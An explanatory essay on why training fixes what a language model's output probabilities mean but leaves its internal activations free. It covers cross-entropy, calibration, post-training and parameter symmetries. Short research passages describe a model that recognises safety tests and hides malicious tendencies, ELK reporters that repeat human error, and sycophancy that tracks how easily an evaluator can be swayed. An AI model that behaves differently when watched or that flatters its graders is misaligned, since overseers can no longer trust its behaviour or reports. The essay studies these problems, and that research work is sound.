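# Why Training Makes a Model's Outputs Easier to Interpret Than Its Internal Activations

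## The claim and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To compute these probabilities, the network produces intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers that the user never sees. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how they produce the model's behaviour. They are hard to read, unlike the final probabilities. One explanation is that training scores the final probabilities against real text but sets no standard for the intermediate numbers.

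### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of many similar layers stacked together. The prompt "So long and thanks for", from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), is convenient for following the computation.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This text has five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table of embeddings. The vectors have a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

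The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Each block of the transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and then add a vector back to it. After L layers the vector at any one position is therefore a plain sum,

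x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L

where x_0 is the token's embedding and f_k is whatever layer k added.

The prediction for the sixth token comes from the stream at the last position, which belongs to "for". Before the first layer, this vector holds little beyond the identity of that word. A transformer with no layers would have to predict from it alone, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model could do is approximate how often one token follows another ("Obama" after "Barack"). The attention layers add information from the rest of the phrase. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 layers, which leaves room for many intermediate results.

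At the top, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix, the unembedding W_U, usually after rescaling it. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product is a list of scores, one per token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probabilities are .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

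An activation is any vector that the network computes on the way from input to output. The network computes new activations for each prompt, whereas its weights, which are the entries of its matrices, stay the same once training has set them.

### What training scores

Training starts from random weights. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes it, the model predicts the next word of a text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

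The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is −ln .44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln .08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". The average of this loss over the training text is the cross-entropy, which *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) gives as the cost function for most modern neural networks.

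Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation begins at the output, where the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus a target, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. If "all" came next, the derivatives are −.56 for "all", +.33 for "the", +.15 for "your" and +.08 for "that", so the step raises the logit for "all" and lowers the other three.

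The calculation runs backwards from there. If p is the list of probabilities and y is the list of targets, the derivative of the loss with respect to the last residual-stream vector is W_Uᵀ(p − y). Applying the chain rule layer by layer then gives the derivative for every weight. This method is called backpropagation, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented it for networks with internal layers.

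This procedure uses the targets y only to compare them with p. It specifies no desired value for an activation, such as the residual stream at layer 5 or the output of layer 40. For each activation, it computes a derivative that measures how the loss would respond if the activation changed, which depends on how the later layers use that activation. The output distribution is thus directly supervised, meaning that the training loss compares it with a target. Training heavily influences activations but does not directly supervise them.

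### The claim in two parts

The claim is that the training loss determines what a language model's outputs mean but not what its internal activations mean. "Meaning" is used narrowly here, and the loss determines an interpretation only if every model that does well on the loss must share it, whatever its weights. To do well, a model must give each possible next token a probability close to the share of texts with the same preceding words that continue with that token. Its activations can be any vectors that produce the right distribution.

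A very small network shows the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues work through one that computes exclusive-or, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its two internal units are h₁, the sum of the inputs, and h₂, that sum minus 1 (or zero, if that would be negative). The output is h₁ − 2h₂. Doubling h₁ and halving the weight that the output puts on it leaves the network's function unchanged.

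| Inputs | h₁, h₂ in the original | h₁, h₂ after rescaling | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 0 |

An output of 1 means "exactly one input is on" in both networks. A 2 in h₁ means "both inputs are on" in the original and "exactly one input is on" in the rescaled version. Someone who knows only that the network solves exclusive-or can interpret its output but not the 2 in h₁. Gradient descent could reach various equivalent solutions, depending on the random starting weights.

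The claim seems to have no single source. Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1986 that learning gets harder with units whose desired states "are not specified by the task". According to the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, hidden layers are so named because the training data do not show what they should produce. For transformers, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that theory gives no reason to expect any one coordinate, a single number in the residual stream, to mean anything in particular. One could mix the numbers together and undo the mixing in the surrounding matrices without changing the function the model computes. They also found that, contrary to the theory, a few coordinates in real models take unusually large values, which they tentatively attribute to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.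 This finding limits how arbitrary the coordinates are but does not show what the large values stand for.

An activation without a fixed meaning can still have a clear meaning in one network. In the 1986 paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the data didn't label anyone's nationality or generation. Yet of the six hidden units that encoded people, one came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another represented generation, and another represented the branch of the family. The network trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the other four right. Those four facts are a held-out measure, which is a test of the model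 that isn't used to train it.

The three researchers found these meanings by inspecting the weights, after adjusting the training slightly to make the weights easier to interpret. With larger networks, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a labelled property from activations. Kalburge (2025) applied the same idea to a richer target, training two-layer networks to recover a whole probability distribution from another network's hidden activations. The inputs determined this distribution exactly. The researcher supplies the label and fits the probe to one network's activations, so a second network that does the same task equally well may need a new probe.

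### What "interpretable" can mean

People call a number interpretable when they know what it stands for, when they know why the model produced it, or when they can trust it as evidence. The claim about training concerns only the first sense. Someone can know exactly what an output stands for without knowing why the model produced it or being able to trust it as evidence.

The .44 for "all" is only an estimate about text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. A high probability for "he" is then clear as a prediction about writing, but it isn't evidence about who professors are.

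The .44 also doesn't show why the model produced it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others. Some of what goes into an answer doesn't appear in it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and it counted to five. They then applied a lens, a method that turns an activation into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. The words near the top included "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the answer.

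Reading an activation correctly may not explain the model's output. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical network that takes two numbers, x and y. In all the data, the pairs fall on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. Its activations can still contain the curve because the data do. An analyst who found the curve there would be right about the activations but would not have learned why the network gives its answers.

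Whether a model's outputs can be trusted is a separate problem, and it is most serious when the model might deceive. Amodei compares judging a model's honesty from its behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may tell you something, but you would not rely on it. In the Anthropic researchers' safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens readings, a sign that the model had registered the scenario as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, malicious tendencies that had not shown before could surface. The model's good conduct in such a test was easy to read but weak evidence of how it would behave when nothing looked like a test. The activations gave better evidence, although they are harder to read.

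### Whether to train a meaning in

If activations lack a fixed meaning because the loss does not score them, scoring them is an obvious remedy. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a small attempt to do this with colours. The project trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, with extra loss terms that organized part of the compressed representation. The aim was to know where key concepts would be without searching for them afterwards.

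Naming a part of the network does not ensure that training will give it the role the name suggests. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, a forum post, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A programmer wants a world model that people can read, so they fix its dynamics to a quantum chemistry simulator and let a search algorithm choose only the starting state and the rules that translate states into observations. The programmer hopes the state will be a readable arrangement of atoms, in which one could spot a diamond. But a simulated world can contain a simulated computer, and the search could well choose a starting state in which such a computer runs a more efficient prediction program. The programmer would then look for diamonds and find none. The post also notes that training does nothing to enforce the roles suggested by the names of the "key", "query" and "value"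 vectors in a transformer's attention layers.

That objection applies to structure that designers label but do not score. An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the training loss that scores something other than the final output. It supplies the missing target, at least on inputs that someone has labelled. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio relies on the same logic in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. In classical probabilistic models, a variable gets its meaning from the examples people provide for it, and a variable without examples may be impossible to query. Bengio proposes writing such variables as sentences in ordinary language, and expects a model that has learned the language to extend it correctly to sentences nobody has labelled. When asked which part of the plan might prove hard, Bengio said the meanings might drift and could not completely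 rule this out.

Even if an internal signal keeps its assigned meaning on the training examples, it may not be trustworthy. Once developers include the signal in the loss, training can lower that loss by changing the signal without changing the behaviour it was meant to reveal. The words "fake" and "fictional" were informative partly because, as far as anyone knows, no training had rewarded the model for showing or hiding them.

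## How a training loss fixes what an output means

### Why the true frequencies give the lowest loss

Suppose that a certain phrase occurs many times in the training text, and that the next token is A in 70% of cases, B in 20% and C in 10%. The model's input is the same each time, so it has to give one set of probabilities for all of them. Let q stand for the true shares and p for the model's probabilities. Weighting the loss for each token, −ln p_i, by how often that token comes next gives the average loss:

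L(p) = −Σ_i q_i ln p_i

Adding and subtracting Σ_i q_i ln q_i splits it into two parts:

L(p) = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i + Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The first part is the entropy of q. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from using p in place of q. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1:

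−Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i) = Σ_i q_i ln(p_i / q_i) ≤ Σ_i q_i (p_i / q_i − 1) = Σ_i p_i − Σ_i q_i = 0

Equality holds only when p_i = q_i for every token, so the average loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

The table compares four possible predictions. Losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The last column gives the average score under a different rule, where the score is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

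| Probabilities for A, B, C | Average loss (lower is better) | Average credit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.54 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.887 | 0.43 |
| 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.956 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.70 |

The true frequencies score better under cross-entropy than either the hesitant or the overconfident prediction. The best strategy under the credit rule, which seems as natural as cross-entropy, is to put all the probability on A. A model that followed this strategy would give the same output whether A's true share was 70% or 99%, so its output would not be a frequency.

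Averaged over all occurrences, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p_i − q_i, the token's predicted probability minus its actual frequency. The derivatives are all zero only when the prediction matches the frequencies. If the frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, a prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives derivatives of −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1.

Cross-entropy does not fix the logits themselves. Adding a constant c to all of them multiplies every term in the softmax by e^c, which cancels:

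exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303 give the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and adding 5 to each logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. A single logit therefore means nothing on its own, but the difference between two logits is always the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the first two logits here, it is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. So even at the output, the loss gives meaning only to quantities that affect it.

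### From exact frequencies to calibration

In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, but Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the resulting error in the probabilities. If the average loss is ε nats above the entropy, the probability of any token, or of any group of tokens, is within √(ε/2) of its true share. The prediction 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 is 0.085 nats above the minimum, so none of its probabilities can be off by more than 0.206. The largest actual error is 0.2, for token A. At an excess of 2 nats, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the error.

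In practice, nobody can check most predictions this way, because a long prompt usually occurs once or never. Researchers instead check a weaker property called calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the predictions a model makes with 70% confidence come true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A forecaster who gave the long-run average every day would also be calibrated, so a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily informative.

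Kalai and colleagues also give a short argument for why ordinary training leads to calibration. They consider all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a number s, and rescale all the model's probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for these texts minus their actual share of the data. If the model gives them 80% and they make up 70%, the derivative is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. At a local minimum, the model's total probability for these texts equals their share of the data, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

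This argument concerns whole strings, but people usually care about the answer a string gives, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to groups of answers with the same meaning. It proves that a model is perfectly calibrated on such groups exactly when no adjustment from a certain simple family would lower its loss. One such adjustment reduces the probability of every "Paris" answer whenever the model's confidence in that group is 70%. Applying the theorem to real models requires assuming that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused.

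To test the theory, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion weights. Their calibration came from a training loss that scored only their token predictions, not their confidence in an answer, as the theory predicts for models that can anticipate which answer they are likely to give.

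### Frequencies in text, not facts

The loss fixes the output's meaning as a forecast of text, and a perfectly calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no errors. The model has learned that a date belongs in the sentence but can't tell the right date from the 364 others, so it spreads probability over many of them. Real training data also contain mistakes and conspiracy theories, and a good forecast of such text includes them.

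The guarantee also covers only the kind of prompt that occurs in training, since L is an average over the training text and a prompt that never appears there doesn't affect it. Kalai and colleagues suggest "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as an example of a question that may be too unusual. The riddle is familiar, but a model could still fail on a less common version of it.

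Generating text also takes a model away from its training data. During training, the model predicts the next token of real text. When it writes a paragraph, it continues text that it partly wrote itself, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes an accumulation of errors to this difference. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a bound on the resulting mismatch. In the worst case, even a small cross-entropy guarantees little about a long generation. The probability a model gives the next token after a real passage therefore has a more reliable meaning than the probability it gives the five-hundredth token of an essay it is writing.

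### What reinforcement learning changes

Most models in public use have gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a grader gives the answer a score called a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result. If p(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward, the quantity to maximize is

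J(p) = Σ_y p(y) R(y)

This has the form of the credit rule in the table. Suppose a question has three candidate answers which, given only the question, have chances of 70%, 20% and 10% of being right. Always giving the first answer earns 0.70 on average, whereas giving each answer in proportion to its chance earns 0.54. The best model therefore gives the first answer with probability 1. That probability describes how often the model gives the answer, while the chance that the answer is right is still 70%.

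*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, every optimum puts all the probability on a single correct answer, but the proof shows only that such an optimum exists. If a question has two acceptable answers, a model that splits its probability evenly between them earns as much reward as one that always gives the same acceptable answer. The reward does not determine the split, so the two probabilities have no fixed meaning.

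Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which changes the optimum to

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p₀ gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, only the first answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5, then the new probability of the first answer is about 0.945. That number combines a frequency in text with a reward, and a reader who sees only the 0.945 can't separate them.

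*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for expected reward can leave a model with much of its probability on one output. Ma and colleagues tracked this as they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model had already gone through post-training and was badly overconfident at the start, so reinforcement learning in this experiment worsened the problem but did not cause all of it.

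*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. A uniform random draw would give 7 only 10% of the time. But people asked for a random number also favour 7, so the 60% figure might partly be a reasonable forecast of what people write. The output alone does not show whether the figure is a poor description of a random draw or a reasonable forecast of human answers.

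### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI published the best-known early measurement in 2023, as calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts cover multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one of the tokens A, B, C and D. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to answers were close to the share of those answers that were correct. Afterwards, the match was clearly worse.

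In more recent work, Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, a version also trained to imitate example answers, and a version then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The first two were trained with cross-entropy and were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated after a last stage of training with a loss that is not a proper scoring rule.

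Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, had post-trained models answer factual questions and then had the corresponding base models score the same answers. Each model's confidence in an answer was the average probability it gave the answer's tokens. To calculate calibration error, they grouped the answers by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. An error of 0.17 means an average gap of 17 percentage points.

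| Model that wrote the answers | Question set | Error with its own confidence | Error with its base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 |
| Olmo2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 |

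The base models do better in every row, but errors of 0.23 to 0.32 on Natural Questions are not good calibration. Averaging over tokens also mixes confidence in the fact with confidence in the wording, and the training loss doesn't determine what that mixture means.

A change of loss can't be the whole explanation either. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that found overconfidence after instruction tuning, which usually keeps the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining but trains the model on example answers. The model's probabilities then become forecasts of how those answers continue. If the answers are nearly always confident and correct, a model that imitates them will probably sound surer than it should on questions it can't answer.

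By contrast, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found that post-trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the base versions. They asked for short written reasoning before each answer and computed confidence over the entire response. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models also become poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reason before answering, so the results may not conflict. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses in the wrong format, which base models presumably produce more often. Even so, their finding is evidence against the claim that post-training always hurts calibration. By September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still stated the usual view that instruction tuning and reinforcement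 learning from human feedback hurt calibration even where accuracy improves.

Developers can restore a frequency meaning by scoring for it. In one approach, the model writes a confidence c after its answer and pays a penalty of (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If answers of this kind are right a fraction r of the time, the average penalty is

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c²

Its derivative is 2(c − r), so the penalty is lowest at c = r. This penalty is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, and under it the written number means the chance that the grader will mark the answer correct. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that such training is necessary because a reward for correctness alone does not produce calibration. Ma and colleagues also trained a stated confidence, rewarding the reasoning and the confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this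 cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy on par with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training can also change token probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models on simple mathematical distributions made their random sampling better controlled, including on distributions they had not seen.

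The scoring rule can even determine what "I don't know" means. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess always has some chance of scoring, so a model tuned to such tests should never abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold t written into the question. An answer with chance r of being right then scores r − (1 − r)t/(1 − t) on average, which is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if r is above t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, and "I don't know" from a model that does well means that its chance of being right is below 90%.

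### When the labels fit two meanings

In all these cases the training target is available, either because the next token is in the text or because a program can check the answer. For some questions, though, people can supply only their own judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this difficulty with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, and one part of it, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering internally.

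The developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues consider two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. As long as people judge the training scenes correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when someone deploys the system and it finds a way of tampering that people can't see.

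The reporter's output has a fixed meaning on the training scenes. The argument about cross-entropy shows that it is the share of such scenes for which a labeller would answer yes. If labellers are always right, this is also the share in which the diamond is there. The two shares are then identical, so the loss is the same under either reading.

If labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the translator. Suppose each reporter gives 99% probability to the answer it computes, and a trick fools the labeller in one scene out of a hundred. The simulator copies the mistake, so its average loss is 0.010. The translator answers that scene correctly, but the label is wrong, so its loss there is 4.6 and its average loss is 0.056. More training on those labels would push the reporter towards repeating what people believe.

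Better labels would separate the two, but Christiano and colleagues describe how each improvement they consider could fail. A person operating the vault could tamper with the camera on purpose and label the scene using what they know about the tampering. If that person exploited one software flaw out of a hundred, an observer who had thought of only three others would miss it, and a reporter that imitated the observer would be penalized for the error. But a reporter that searched human knowledge more thoroughly would find the flaw and still fail on tampering that no human understands. AI assistants could expand human understanding, but the predictor might gain knowledge in training faster than any assistant could explain it. People might even adopt the most predictive model of the world that a computer could find, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people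 could then no longer write the labels.

Another option is to leave the labels unchanged and add a term to the loss that favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, on the assumption that a simulator would ignore most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary as required without describing what had happened in the vault.

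These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. The translator may well be the simpler of the two, since the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) offer some encouragement in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted probes to the models' activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in telling true from false, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. However, the researchers knew the correct answers throughout, unlike the people watching the vault.

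*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which training rewarded two meanings of an output almost equally. A model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values of s were evenly spread, their average was 1, so honesty and flattery earned the same on average. The model accepted about 47% of wrong answers before training and about 48% after.

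In another version, the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, so the model could infer whether honesty or flattery would be rewarded. When tested with a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a kind absent from training, the model accepted about 22% of wrong answers on average. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users who were wrong.

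## Why the same loss leaves internal activations undetermined

The exclusive-or network and its rescaled version gave the same outputs from different activations, so a loss computed only from outputs is the same for both. Many changes besides rescaling also alter the activations without altering the outputs, and the simplest example needs only two matrices.

### A matrix inserted between two linear maps

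Consider a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix A to get an activation h, then multiplies h by a matrix B to get the output. Choose any matrix M that has an inverse, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The activation changes from h to Mh, but the output stays the same because M⁻¹ undoes M:

(BM⁻¹)(MA)x = BAx

The table follows the input x = (2, 1) through both versions, with M having the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1).

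| | Original network | After inserting M |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first map | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Activation | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Rows of the second map | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (−1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Output | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

In the original network, the first entry of the activation is the first input. In the other network, the first entry is the second input, and the second entry is the sum of the two inputs. A probe that reads the first input from the original activation has the weights (1, 0). When the inputs are 2 and 1, the same probe gives 1 instead of 2 on the other network. A probe refitted to that network has the weights (−1, 1) and gives −1 + 3 = 2, which is correct. Inserting M changed how the network encodes the inputs without losing any information about them.

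*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind. Many are possible, because if the activation has 1,000 entries, M has a million, and almost any values for those entries give an invertible matrix.

### Units, attention and the residual stream

Most networks put a nonlinear function between their linear maps, which rules out most choices of M. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the first map produces (2, −1), which ReLU turns into (2, 0). If M acts before ReLU, the vector becomes (−1, 1), ReLU turns that into (0, 1), and M⁻¹ gives (1, 0). The next layer then receives (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), so the output can change.

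Two kinds of change still leave the network's outputs the same. We can reorder the units, as long as their weights move with them. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The doubled unit in the exclusive-or network was an example. So only the order and scale of the units in a ReLU layer are free to vary, but the loss still doesn't make unit 412 in one training run correspond to unit 412 in another.

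Other parts of a transformer can change in more ways without affecting the loss. An attention layer uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector to set how much one token position takes from another. Zhao and colleagues show that, in the standard formula, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the matching inverse leaves every dot product the same. The loss depends on how queries and keys combine, so it does not determine either one alone.

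In the residual stream, normalization limits which transformations can leave the model's output unchanged. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. A general invertible matrix changes lengths and would interfere with this step, but a rotation preserves them. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that rotating the whole stream therefore need not change the model's output. One multiplies the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, by the inverse of Q. All layers have to use the same Q because they add their results to one stream. The same argument covers reflections. Older transformers use a slightly different normalization, LayerNorm, but the paper shows how to convert them to RMSNorm first by moving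 LayerNorm's extra steps into the neighbouring matrices.

"SliceGPT" rotated the streams of existing models so that most of the variation fell into as few coordinates as possible, then deleted the coordinates with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks for which it was given no examples. The deletion caused the small loss in performance, since the rotation alone doesn't change the model's outputs.

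Elhage and colleagues checked the invariance in their 2023 study of residual-stream coordinates by applying a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters and a test loss of about 3.02 nats. The rotation changed the loss far less than retraining the model from different random starting weights does.

### What equal outputs do determine

The output distribution does constrain the last activation, the vector that the unembedding multiplies. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of the same width always give the same probabilities, a single linear map relates their last activations. In general, a quantity is called identifiable if the model's output distribution determines it, perhaps up to a simple transformation such as this linear map.

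The proof is short. Write f(x) for the last activation on prompt x and u_i for the row of W_U that belongs to token i, so that the token's logit is u_i·f(x). The probabilities fix the differences between logits, so if a second model, marked with a prime, gives the same probabilities, then for any two tokens i and j and every prompt

(u_i − u_j)·f(x) = (u′_i − u′_j)·f′(x)

Let d be the number of entries in f(x). Choose d pairs of tokens and stack the differences u_i − u_j as the rows of a matrix D, and do the same for the second model to get D′. Then D f(x) = D′ f′(x), and so

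f′(x) = (D′)⁻¹ D f(x)

The matrix (D′)⁻¹D is the same for every prompt, so the second model's last activations are the first model's multiplied by this one matrix, just as Mh is h multiplied by M.

The proof requires D and D′ to have inverses. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 entries in its last activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 required.

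The two-matrix example fails the condition if its outputs, 2 and 3, are the logits of a two-token vocabulary. Softmax depends only on the difference between them, which is 1. The activation (700, 1) would produce the logits 700 and 701 and therefore the same probabilities, so the first entry could take any value. Adding a third token with the row (0, 0) would prevent this, because its logit would stay at 0 and changing the first entry would change the probabilities.

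*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have last activations of different sizes. Two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their last activations that affect the output. The remaining parts, such as the 700 above, can differ in any way.

Marconato and colleagues also prove that some patterns occur in all the models with a given distribution or in none of them. Suppose a linear probe on a model's last activation for a text can recover how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?" if it came next. If the pattern lies in the parts of the activation that affect the output, such a probe exists for every model with the same distribution. This comes close to a fixed meaning, although each model needs a probe with different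 weights.

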